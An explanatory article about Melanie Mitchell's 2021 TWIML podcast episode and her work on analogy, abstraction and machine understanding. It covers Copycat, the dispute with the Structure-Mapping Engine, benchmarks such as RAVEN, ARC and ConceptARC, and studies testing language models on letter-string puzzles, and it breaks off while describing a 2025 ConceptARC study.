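# Melanie Mitchell's TWIML AI Podcast interview and her views on machine understanding and AGI

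## The 2021 episode and its background

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. She works on how people and machines form abstractions and make analogies, and she doubts many claims about how close AI is to human intelligence. On 15 March 2021 she was the guest on episode 464 of the TWIML AI Podcast, Sam Charrington's interview programme about machine learning. The episode, "Complexity and Intelligence", runs to just under 33 minutes, according to Podknife's directory entry, *Complexity and Intelligence with Melanie Mitchell* (2021). It is the only episode listed on her TWIML guest page, *Melanie Mitchell*.

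According to the show notes, TWIML's *Complexity and Intelligence with Melanie Mitchell* (2021), Charrington and Mitchell began with complex systems, the understanding of intelligence, and her recent work on getting AI systems to make analogies. They next discussed the problem of defining intelligence and examples of social learning, which is learning from and with others through imitation, teaching and shared culture. They then discussed frameworks that might help machines understand analogies, the established benchmarks (standard tests) for that ability, and whether social learning could help machines acquire it. They finished with the state of AI and whether current approaches can achieve intelligence.

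TWIML's page has the recording but no transcript, and the notes include none of her answers. Her views on the same subjects appear in interviews published in April and July 2021 and in the report of a workshop held at her institute the same month as the episode.

### Mitchell's work before the episode

Mitchell came to AI from mathematics through Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In the Quanta Magazine podcast *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots*, she told the mathematician Steven Strogatz that the book was about how something like intelligence can emerge from a brain whose 100 billion or so neurons are not themselves intelligent. (Quanta released the podcast on 19 April 2021, but the recording is probably a good deal older, because in it she is about to leave for a year at the Santa Fe Institute, where she has been a professor since 2020.) Hofstadter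 supervised her doctorate at the University of Michigan. She finished it in 1990 with Copycat, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters.

Mitchell spent much of the following decade on complex systems, according to her *Curriculum Vita*. She directed the Santa Fe Institute's programme on adaptive computation from 1992 to 1999 and worked on genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by simulating mutation and selection. She and her colleagues used them to evolve cellular automata that could carry out computations. A cellular automaton is a grid of simple cells that computes as a whole, though each cell updates based only on its neighbours. She taught at Portland State University from 2004 to 2020 and published *Complexity: A Guided Tour* in 2009.

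### The five readings

Mitchell wrote or co-wrote three of the five readings in the show notes. *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) is her book on the field for general readers. Common sense was the main topic when she discussed the book on the Preposterous Universe podcast, in the episode *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*. For example, people take it for granted that a table is solid and that a tree will not cross the road, but machines have trouble learning such things. In the book, Mitchell also asks why parents want a child to join the chess club. As she explained to Strogatz, they expect chess to make the child a better thinker, whereas AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, got better only at the game.

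Her second item is *Next Wave Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper in which Jenkins, Lopresti and Mitchell (2020) told American policymakers what problems they thought the field had to solve next. They wrote that machine learning needed ways to use existing knowledge alongside its huge data sets, to work without experts labelling the data, and to learn causes as well as correlations. They also raised open questions about incentives for ethical use and about who is liable when an AI system takes over a person's task. The third item, *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021), reviews the frameworks and benchmarks discussed in the middle of the episode.

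The remaining two readings are by other researchers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can achieve any level of skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. AlphaZero, for example, played millions of games against itself. Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice, and he designed a set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to do this. The last reading is *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns that people could lose control of machines more powerful than themselves. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, according to a summary by his research centre (CHAI, *Human Compatible Out In Stores*,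 2019).

### AI in March 2021

The most discussed AI system at the time was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in mid-2020. GPT-3 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The original GPT-3 only continued whatever text a user typed in. Developers now usually train such models further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, which offered the general public a conversational model, came out in November 2022, twenty months after the episode.

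Three weeks after the episode, Mitchell discussed GPT-3 with Jeremie Harris (2021) in *Existential risk from AI*, an interview for the Towards Data Science podcast. The coherence of its text surprised her. She attributed it to statistical association, of the kind that lets a phone match sounds to words. She thought the model had no rich internal picture of the world, because when questioned it produced nonsense that no child would say. Harris objected that GPT-3 could sometimes add three-digit numbers in combinations it had apparently never seen. Mitchell replied that occasional success may be enough for a product if a person checks the output, but that general intelligence requires the ability to be robust.

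She had the same complaint about the whole field as about GPT-3. Programs had become very good at single tasks such as translation, speech recognition and Go, but they coped badly with change. She told Strogatz about a DeepMind system that far outscored people at the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The system failed when the paddle was moved up a few pixels. She said it had learned patterns of pixels and had no concept of a paddle or a ball. Such unexpected failures, in situations that differ from those a system was built for or trained on, are called brittleness. They are dangerous on the road, where, in an example she gave Harris, a self-driving car may mistake a picture of a person on the back of a bus for a pedestrian. Engineers can set how certain the car must be of an obstacle before it brakes, but a low threshold makes it stop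 for nothing and a high one lets it hit somebody. Neither setting gives the car a human driver's knowledge of how a tumbleweed differs from a cinder block.

Shortcut learning is one source of brittleness. The system gets right answers from incidental patterns in the data without learning the intended concept, so it does well only on tests that contain the same patterns. Mitchell described how this affects analogy research in a July 2021 Quanta Magazine article, *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*. In her account, one group reports 80% on a new test, then another finds statistical quirks that let a machine score well without generalising and publishes a new data set on which the first machine does horribly, and the cycle repeats.

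The opposite of all this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Mitchell told Strogatz that general intelligence is the capacity to do many tasks and to apply what one learns in one area to another. She was less comfortable with the term when Harris used it. She said that some people deny general intelligence exists and that, although she did not necessarily agree, the term needed fleshing out. It still does, because of the rival definitions that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares, those based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems already meet them, while Chollet's risks being so narrow that it measures skill at one kind of puzzle.

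### Intelligence as a complex system

A complex system has many fairly simple parts whose interactions produce behaviour that no part could produce alone. Ant colonies are a standard example. Each ant follows simple rules about when to leave a chemical marker, and together the markers form a map of where the food is.

It is not very controversial that minds arise from neurons in some such way, but Mitchell's claim about the abilities themselves is more contentious. She told Harris that intelligence has many dimensions, which are so entangled that she did not think anyone could separate them. Computer scientists tend to picture an AI as a brain in a vat, with input on one side and output on the other, and some expect to give it human reasoning without human tiredness, emotion or bias. She doubted that such a "pure" intelligence could exist. She also said that she might be wrong, and that her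 real point was how little anyone understands intelligence.

At a workshop at Santa Fe in March 2021, fifteen speakers from fields as far apart as philosophy and neurology explained what they meant by intelligence. Mitchell led the project behind the workshop with Melanie Moses of the University of New Mexico. The report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), includes Mitchell's own tentative view. She suggests that an intelligent being has a model of itself and its surroundings, which it can run forward to make predictions. It can act on the world, either by handling objects or by changing what others think. It can also abstract from particular cases and apply the lesson to situations that are similar in relevant ways.

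Not everyone there would have agreed. The neuroscientist John Krakauer thought that a good deal of intelligent-looking behaviour needs no model. In old experiments, a decapitated frog still wiped an irritant off its skin, and switched legs when the experimenter amputated the one it was using. David Krakauer, the institute's president, was more willing than most to call competence in a narrow domain intelligent. By that standard, the chess programs that Mitchell wants to exclude would count as intelligent. Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist, doubted that anyone can properly define the word.

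The evidence for entanglement comes from living things. Millhouse and colleagues observe that evolution is the only process known to have produced robust general intelligence, and that in people it also produced curiosity, imitation and cooperation. This is a reason to take these traits seriously as ingredients of general intelligence, but it cannot show that they are indispensable, because nobody has yet seen general intelligence arise any other way. Another speaker, the biologist Ricard Solé, suggested mapping the space of possible intelligences and asking which parts nature has filled. A machine could in principle occupy one of the empty parts.

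### Social learning

In these months, Mitchell most emphasized the need to understand other people. She told Harris that humans most likely have big brains because they had to deal with a complex social environment. They need a theory of mind, an understanding of what others want and believe that is good enough to predict what they will do. She acknowledged that social media platforms predict people "all too well", but said they do so by association, without a rich model of human behaviour.

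At the workshop, the psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that the long human childhood is a period for exploring, and that adults make it possible by providing food while grandparents enrich it by passing on what they know. David Krakauer, who had studied competitive solvers of Rubik's cube, described how the community's performance rises in steps because individuals need time to master each better technique. John Krakauer gave the example of juggling. A few spoken instructions are enough to start a person practising, but without them the skill is very hard to learn. Other animals, which cannot understand the instructions, are almost impossible to teach. Millhouse and colleagues saw broad agreement in the talks that social groups act as scaffolding for learning. Some speakers went further and treated intelligence itself as a property of the group.

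Machines had little of this in 2021. Mitchell told Strogatz about imitation learning, in which a machine learns by copying a person. Doing this properly requires working out what the person is trying to achieve, and she called the existing attempts "very primitive". Reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaZero, rewards a program for good moves, but the reward is only a number added to a register. Programs take in data passively, without a child's desperate desire to know and try things. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that researchers might bring up a machine like a child. DARPA, the American military's research agency, was funding a modest version of that idea, a research program to give machines the common sense of an 18-month-old.

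Mitchell said she would bet that no system can reach human intelligence without growing up in a human social and cultural world. Harris raised the case of sociopaths, who can be clever without caring about anyone. She answered that they are a poor comparison for a machine with no upbringing, because they too grew up among people and have emotions, with some particular deficit. When Harris asked whether a machine that could predict human behaviour without being socialised would change her mind, she said she did not know. LLMs make that question more pressing, and her bet does not settle whether they count as socialised. Their training text is a product of human culture, so in one sense they learn from other people on an enormous scale, but GPT-3 had no teacher, no playmates and nobody to imitate.

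Social learning is also connected to analogy, as the show notes mention and as Mitchell explained to Quanta Magazine in July. She said that to understand another person, you put yourself in their position and map your own mind onto theirs, which is already an analogy.

In the same interview she answered the episode's closing question about current approaches as it applies to abstraction. She said some people would argue that systems like GPT-3 will eventually learn to abstract if they get enough data, "but I don't think so." Her intuition was that a machine would probably also need some kind of body, though she called the issue controversial and said the field had no consensus on it. She had told Harris that her belief would shift if a machine passed the version of the Turing test used in a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, in which expert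 judges question the machine for hours. The bet is on whether a machine will pass by 2029, and a pass would surprise her and count as evidence of some general intelligence. Her other marker in July was ARC, which no system could then handle. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) acknowledges that reasoning models have since come close to the top score on the original puzzles, and asks whether the models have the competence that the puzzles are supposed to measure.

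## Abstraction and analogy: Copycat and ARC

A computer-vision program can label a photograph of the Golden Gate as a bridge, but people also understand the bridge of a nose, the bridge of a song and a bridge loan, and they can say what lies on either side of a bridge across the gender gap. Mitchell uses these examples in her 2021 review to introduce two connected abilities, abstraction and analogy. Abstraction extends a concept to new situations that share its essence but not its surface. People do this by analogy, seeing that two situations are alike in essence and mapping the parts of one onto the other. For example, a bridge loan carries a borrower over a gap in time, much as a bridge carries a driver over a gap in the ground.

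Mitchell argues that people make analogies all the time. Someone who answers a friend's story with "the same thing happened to me" is making an analogy, because the two events may look quite different. People who called the 2020 pandemic a tsunami, a fire or a war were also making analogies. She takes this view from Hofstadter, who defines a concept as "a package of analogies". His research group at Indiana University, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, holds that a brain makes analogies many times per second.

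The bridge examples show that people apply one concept to very different things. They are weaker evidence that people always do this by analogy, since a person can also learn "bridge loan" as a fixed phrase. Mitchell lists several other psychological theories of concepts, including ones based on typical examples or mental simulation. Her claim about machines is more modest. She thought they were brittle at least partly because they lacked abstraction and analogy.

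### How Copycat works

Copycat, the computer program Mitchell wrote for her doctorate, solves puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Almost everyone answers ijl. Hofstadter devised the puzzles as miniature situations, in which letters stand for objects and the step from a letter to its successor in the alphabet stands for any relation between objects, such as being a parent or a neighbour. In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter and Mitchell (1994) explain that they left out the shapes and sounds of letters, and any words the letters might spell, because they wanted to study thought in general rather than knowledge of the alphabet.

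The program's permanent knowledge is a network of about 60 concepts, including the 26 letters, "successor", "predecessor", "leftmost", "rightmost", "group" and "opposite". Links join related concepts, and the shorter a link is, the more easily one concept can replace the other, a substitution called a conceptual slippage. The links change length during a run. For example, the link between "successor" and "predecessor" and the link between "left" and "right" are both labeled "opposite". When "opposite" becomes active, both links shorten and both slippages become more likely. The designers also gave each concept a fixed depth. Deep concepts such as "opposite" stay active longer and resist slippage more than shallow ones such as a particular letter, because Hofstadter and Mitchell think good analogies preserve deep concepts and let shallow ones change.

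The workspace is a short-term memory that starts with only the letters of the three strings. Perceptual agents, small pieces of code, then add structure to it. One agent may check whether two neighbouring letters are identical or successive, and another may bond them. Others collect bonded letters into groups, or link a letter in one string to its counterpart in another. Agents can also destroy what earlier agents built. No central routine directs the agents. Each waits in a pool, and the program picks the next one at random, with more urgent agents more likely to be chosen.

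Every new structure activates the matching concept in the network, and active concepts release agents that look for more of the same, so what the program has found affects what it looks for next. In the Computing Community Consortium's *Interview with Melanie Mitchell Part 1*, Mitchell contrasted this constant feedback with most neural networks, where information flows only from input to output.

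A number called the temperature sets how random all these decisions are. It starts at 100, when the workspace has no structure, and falls as agents build structures that fit together. Suppose one letter has twice as strong a claim on an agent's attention as another. At a middling temperature, the agent picks the stronger letter twice as often. At a high temperature it picks the two about equally, and at a low temperature it picks the stronger one far more than twice as often. Mitchell and Hofstadter (1989), in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, compare this to gambling on a slot machine with two arms whose payoffs are unknown. The best strategy is to keep trying both arms but play the one that has paid better more and more often.

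### Two puzzles

Suppose that abc changes to abd, and Copycat has to change ppqqrrss in the same way. Agents bond a to b and b to c as successors and make abc into a group. In the longer string, they tend to bond identical neighbours first, because the program has a built-in bias towards sameness. This produces the groups pp, qq, rr and ss, which are in alphabetical order, so the string has the same structure as abc with groups in place of letters. An agent links c to ss because both are at the right-hand end, and the concept "letter" slips to "group". The program has described the first change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". The slippage turns this into "replace the rightmost group by its successor", and the answer is ppqqrrtt.

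Without the slippage, the answer would be ppqqrrst, which ignores the pairs. Because the program makes random choices, it can give either kind of answer. The GitHub group fargonauts publishes a Python version of Copycat, with sample output for ten runs on the shorter string ppqqrr. Six runs ended in ppqqss, with an average final temperature of 23.4, and four ended in ppqqrs, with an average of 37.3.

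The other puzzle begins with the same change but asks about xyz, and z has no successor. Many people answer xya, but the designers ruled this out by making the alphabet stop at z. Mitchell and Hofstadter's 1989 paper follows one run in detail:

- Agents link c to z, because both are rightmost, and begin bonding letters as successors. The temperature falls from 100 to 76 and then 71.
- Both strings become groups of successors running from left to right. Everything fits, and the temperature drops almost to zero.
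- The program tries to replace z by its successor and fails. The temperature jumps back to 100, which makes existing structures easier to break. The failure also activates the concept Z, and the activation spreads to "last in the alphabet" and from there to "first in the alphabet".
- An agent links a to z. This takes two slippages, from "leftmost" to "rightmost" and from "first" to "last". On most runs the link never forms or soon breaks, but on this one it survives.
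- Other agents rebuild xyz as a group of predecessors running from right to left. The temperature falls to 60 and keeps falling. "Rightmost letter" has become "leftmost letter", "successor" has become "predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

Copycat rarely produced wyz and more often gave xyd, using the rule "replace the rightmost letter by D". Neither answer is strictly wrong: xyd repeats the literal change, while wyz comes from seeing the two strings as mirror images, one starting at the beginning of the alphabet and the other finishing at its end. Mitchell and Hofstadter prefer wyz and call it insightful.

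The final temperature gave them a rough measure of this kind of quality, though they had not planned this when they designed the program. *The Right Concept at the Right Time* (Mitchell and Hofstadter, 1990) reports about 650 runs on a puzzle in which abc again changes to abd and the program must change mrrjjj. The most frequent answer, mrrkkk, had an average final temperature of 42. A rarer answer, mrrjjjj, averaged 14. It depends on counting the letters in each group, so that 1-2-3 becomes 1-2-4. Mitchell and Hofstadter concluded that an answer's obviousness is independent of its elegance. But the temperature depends partly on the depths they had assigned to the concepts, so a low temperature for an elegant answer may partly reflect their own taste.

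Mitchell also gave the puzzles to people. She told the Computing Community Consortium that the program matched people "to some extent". Her critics welcomed the experiment but called the results mixed.

### The dispute with the Structure-Mapping Engine

Those critics had built a rival program, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), based on a theory by the psychologist Dedre Gentner. SME starts from two finished descriptions written as logical statements, for example one of the solar system and one of the atom. It pairs statements that use the same relation, such as "revolves around", and then pairs the things they relate, matching the planet with the electron and the sun with the nucleus. Each item may have only one partner. SME then ranks the possible mappings and favours those that preserve whole systems of connected relations, especially causal ones, so a detail like the sun's colour counts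 for little.

Mitchell accepts that people prefer such systematic analogies. Her main objection is that SME starts with descriptions already written for it, when building them is the hard part. When Joe Biden called himself a "bridge" to a future generation of leaders, he invited a comparison with bridges like the Golden Gate. A programmer could describe the Golden Gate as a relation among the bridge, San Francisco and Marin County, but Biden's bridge as a relation between only Biden and the future generation. The two statements would not pair up, because one relates three things and the other relates two. People change such descriptions as they go, and Mitchell thinks a program must also build its representation of a situation while it maps one situation onto another. She also doubted that SME's search through possible pairings would scale up.

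David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter had put the objection more strongly in 1992, arguing that perception cannot be separated from the rest of cognition even in principle. In *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998), Forbus, Gentner and colleagues replied that two processes can depend on each other and still be distinct. The heart and lungs, for example, depend on each other, yet physiologists have learned a great deal by studying them separately.

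Forbus and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people compared an ambiguous figure with one of two others. People who compared it with a three-pronged figure said it had three prongs, and people who compared it with a four-pronged figure said it had four. This seems to favour Copycat's designers, since the comparison changed how people saw the figure. Forbus and colleagues explain the result by a cycle in which a rough description leads to a first mapping, the mapping suggests where to look again, and the new details lead to a better mapping.

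They also had a program that worked this way, called PHINEAS, which includes SME. It was given a description of a hot brick cooling in water but had no theory of heat. It found a stored example of liquid flowing until two pressures were equal, mapped pressure onto temperature, and built a theory of heat flow. It then checked the theory against the original observations.

Forbus and colleagues argued that Copycat is itself inflexible. It can match "successor" with "predecessor" only because its designers put a link between them. Suppose abc changes to abd, and the puzzle is to change "Mercury, Venus, Earth" in the same way. SME could choose "Mercury, Venus, Mars" if it had the order of the letters and the order of the planets. Copycat would also need someone to specify in advance that distance from the sun can correspond to position in the alphabet. Burns and Holyoak (1994) made a related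 point with ACME, another mapping program that Mitchell had criticised. They ran it on letter strings using only knowledge that Copycat also has. ACME produced the most common answers of people and of Copycat, along with some human answers that Copycat cannot produce.

PHINEAS is good evidence against the claim that the two processes are inseparable in principle, because it alternates between them using separate modules. It is a weaker answer to Mitchell's practical complaint, since its input was already in the vocabulary of qualitative physics. But Copycat's input was just as neatly prepared, because someone had already identified the letters, so neither program had to interpret a raw scene.

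Mitchell concedes several limitations of Copycat in the 2021 review. Its concept network was built by hand, and although the program adapts its concepts to new situations, it cannot learn new ones and starts every run from the same state. It is also given both situations to compare, whereas a person often has to recall the relevant one. She calls the architecture and the tuning of its parameters "complicated and somewhat ad hoc". According to the *Metacat Home Page*, which describes a successor program, Copycat also had no insight into how it reached its answers.

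### RAVEN and misleading accuracy

Deep neural networks seemed to avoid the need for hand-built concepts, because they learn directly from images. Researchers tried them on puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures that change according to a pattern along the rows and columns. The last square is blank, and the test-taker chooses which of eight figures belongs there. A system built around SME had solved 56 of the 60 problems in the standard test, but people had first divided the images into separate objects for it.

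Sixty problems are far too few to train a neural network, so researchers wrote programs to generate more. Mitchell describes the results. Barrett and colleagues trained networks on 1.2 million generated puzzles, and their best network answered 63% of new ones correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It did notably worse when the new puzzles used combinations or values missing from its training. Zhang and colleagues suspected that these puzzles were too alike, so in 2019 they produced a more varied set of 70,000, called RAVEN. The same type of network scored 15% on it. The best network they tested scored 60%, and college students scored about 84%.

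Other groups soon raised the machine scores on RAVEN. Then Hu and colleagues found a flaw in the answer choices. The program that generated the puzzles made each of the seven wrong answers by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large black pentagon, one wrong answer might be a large black circle and another a large white pentagon. Most of the choices are therefore black, most are pentagons and most are large, so anyone can find the right answer by taking the most common value of each attribute.

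To test whether networks could use this shortcut, Hu and colleagues trained one on the eight answer choices without the grid. It scored about 90%, higher than the students who saw the whole question.

This result shows that a high score on RAVEN is not enough to establish that a network has worked out the pattern, though it does not prove that every high-scoring network used the shortcut. Hu and colleagues made a corrected version, Impartial-RAVEN, and some methods that had done well on the original did much worse on it. Mitchell was not sure the corrected version was free of subtler flaws.

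Her more basic objection was that Raven's test is supposed to measure a general ability that people have acquired elsewhere, so extensive practice on it would make a person's score meaningless. The networks had practised on at least tens of thousands of examples, and they could not transfer what they learned to any other task.

### ARC and Mitchell's proposals for better tests

Chollet designed ARC to make that kind of practice useless. Each task shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares, with the second grid a transformed version of the first. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has to produce its transformed version, square by square. There are no answer choices to compare, and each task has its own rule, which the test-taker must infer from the few examples.

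Chollet wanted a fair comparison between people and machines, so the tasks don't depend on language or other schooling. They draw on what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, goals, numbers and space that she thinks people have from birth. He made 1,000 tasks by hand and kept some of them hidden. Because hand-made tasks are scarce, developers can't generate unlimited training data, and there is no generating program for a machine to reverse-engineer. Mitchell quotes him as saying that a benchmark should be a game "for which it is not possible to practice in advance".

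In 2020 the website Kaggle ran a three-month contest on hidden ARC tasks. Programs could submit three answers to each task and got credit if any was right. The best entries solved about 20% of the tasks. Chollet told Mitchell that none of the entries used an approach likely to generalise, and she concluded that the challenge was still "wide open". That was fair in early 2021, though scores have since risen much higher.

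Mitchell ends the review with proposals for measuring progress, and RAVEN's history explains most of them. She wants tasks that need little or no training, because analogy is essentially about coping with something new. She wants test-takers to produce their own answers where possible. People should write the problems, keep them hidden from developers and replace them regularly, since developers can learn about even a hidden test by repeatedly submitting programs to it. She also wants researchers to test each system in several domains. Copycat would do badly by that standard because it works only on letter strings.

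Mitchell recommends simplified domains like ARC and letter strings over photographs or ordinary language. Simplified domains make it clear what knowledge a test assumes, and they reduce the temptation to read human meanings into a machine's output. She admits that they may fail to capture what matters in real situations. Other researchers think general abilities will come only from much richer data, and the success of LLMs has since made that argument harder to dismiss.

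Mitchell also proposes measuring robustness as well as accuracy. If a system solves one puzzle about things that increase steadily, researchers should give it variations with more objects, irrelevant distractions, or a more abstract kind of increase. The system should solve most of these if it has the concept, but start to fail if it relies on a shortcut. The original ARC tasks did not come in such sets of variations, so Mitchell's group later created ConceptARC, which organizes its puzzles by the concept each one tests.

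## Do language models understand? Tests and disputes

Copycat dealt only with letters and ARC only with coloured squares. LLMs write about everything, so the argument over whether machines have concepts became an argument over whether they understand language. In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural-language processing, 51% of the 480 who answered agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, set out the case for each side. (Her co-author is David Krakauer.)

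Those who think language models understand language cite the models' fluency and test scores. Google's PaLM, for example, often matched or beat people on standard tests such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some proponents hold that a word's meaning is largely its role among other words, which a model can learn from text. Many also expect larger networks with more data to close any remaining gap.

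Sceptics reply that predicting words teaches a model the form of language without the meaning. An LLM can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle. They attribute the impression that LLMs understand to the Eliza effect, people's readiness to credit a machine with a mind when it talks even a little like a person. The effect is named after Eliza, a simple 1960s chatbot that fooled some of its users.

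Mitchell and Krakauer also point to shortcut learning, in which a model uses incidental clues to answer test items. An LLM called BERT came close to human scores on a test that involved choosing the statement that fitted an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they rewrote the items to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that much larger models could find subtler clues in any test and score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. For them, humanlike understanding means having concepts, which are internal models of things and events that include what causes what. These internal models are compact and need little data, just as Newton's account of the planets is more compact than Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles.

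They leave open whether this is the only kind of understanding. If enormous systems of correlations can do what concepts do, or things that people cannot, it may make sense to call that a new, nonhuman form of understanding. It would suit problems with vast amounts of data, while human understanding would suit problems with little data and clear causes.

*The Singleton Fallacy* had already argued that there is more than one kind of understanding, that LLMs have one of them, and that sceptics bear the burden of proof. *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes that LLMs build their own form of understanding from text. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer's survey neither defines understanding nor explains how to test for it.

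When Mitchell returned to Strogatz's podcast for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), recorded that July, he asked her what would count as evidence of understanding. She doubted that there is any single notion of real understanding, and mentioned a philosopher who had distinguished 25 types. Her group looks at dimensions of understanding. For instance, a chatbot can write a coherent short story and then give strange answers to questions about it. She suggested that deep understanding might be understanding along many dimensions at once.

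### Clever Hans and the six principles

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to reveal. A student who has memorised a solution performs well without the competence. People can also have an ability and fail to show it. Jean Piaget saw that young babies did not look for hidden objects and concluded that they did not know the objects still existed. Later psychologists argued that babies do know, but forget to search or cannot coordinate the movements.

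Mitchell's favourite example is Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s who answered sums by tapping his hoof. An official investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans could not do arithmetic, but he was very good at reading faces. He stopped tapping when people's expressions changed slightly and unintentionally at the right number. Mitchell compares Hans to an AI system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers and could still answer them when researchers left the diagrams out.

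Many people call LLMs an "alien intelligence", because they learn and work so differently from human beings. In a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, Mitchell proposed studying them with methods developed for babies and animals. She set out six principles in a written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*:

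- Beware of seeing human traits in other beings. What looks like a smile on a monkey is a sign of terror.
- Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments. In 2007 psychologists reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it down. A second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top in the helping scene only. In their experiments the infants went for whichever scene had the bouncing. In 2024 a repeat of the original study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.
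- Vary the test items, as she had already proposed in her 2021 review.
- Be curious about how the system gets its answers.
- Consider performance as against competence.
- Analyse the errors, and publish negative results.

These principles would be familiar to a psychologist. Mitchell complains that computer scientists rarely learn them, and she admits that she never had to take a course in experimental method herself. But researchers can follow the principles and still disagree, as the dispute over letter strings shows.

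### Letter strings in altered alphabets

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 letter-string puzzles like Copycat's in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). GPT-3 did better overall than 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3 without training for it. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 did badly once they made simple changes to the puzzles and used an invented alphabet, while people still did well.

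Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test of the same kind. They moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each puzzle. If b and u swap places, for example, the alphabet begins aucd. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar. The models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet, so they had at least processed the instructions.

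Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered a different explanation. These puzzles require counting to find a letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and LLMs count badly. The researchers therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One of their alphabets begins x y l k w b f z t, so if the rule is to move the last letter two places on, kwbf becomes kwbt. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the positions, though nobody had told it to, and then worked out the rule. Webb and colleagues list 50 errors on 120 puzzles, so it got 58% right, a score statistically indistinguishable from people's. On one type of puzzle, it didn't use code to check the size of the step and got nine out of ten wrong.

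This is a good argument about competence, since a person who fails a geometry test because they don't have their glasses may still know geometry. But the argument does not easily explain another result, which Lewis and Mitchell published after the reply. Webb and colleagues had also invented a version of Raven's matrices that uses digits, with the blank always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to other positions, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's scores rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could find the blank in all nine positions when asked, so its score did not fall because it couldn't locate the blank.

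The comparison with people is less one-sided than the simplest puzzles suggest. On puzzles with one added complication, such as doubled letters or reversed order, people got only 36% right and GPT-4 got 27%, and people did much worse when these puzzles used symbols. People had also worked through an example and seen its solution, which the models had not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this kind of difference as a common source of unfair comparisons. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the versions of GPT-4 in these experiments date from 2022 to early 2024, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The results are therefore good evidence that those older models were brittle, but they provide little evidence about today's models.

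### Right grids, wrong rules

Reasoning models greatly raised scores on ARC. The best program in the 2024 contest solved about 54% of the hidden puzzles, up from 20% in 2020. Soon afterwards, a preliminary version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on another hidden set at a low setting and 88% at a high one, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. The average person scores 64% on a somewhat easier public set. By 2026 the best models had nearly perfect scores on the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, so Chollet and his colleagues had moved on to ARC-AGI-2, which is harder, and ARC-AGI-3, which is interactive.

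In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025; since revised for NeurIPS 2026), Mitchell's group tested whether such models get the right grids for the right reasons. They gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 test items in ConceptARC, each of which tests one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. The models had to produce the output grid and state the rule in words. The researchers then judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong.

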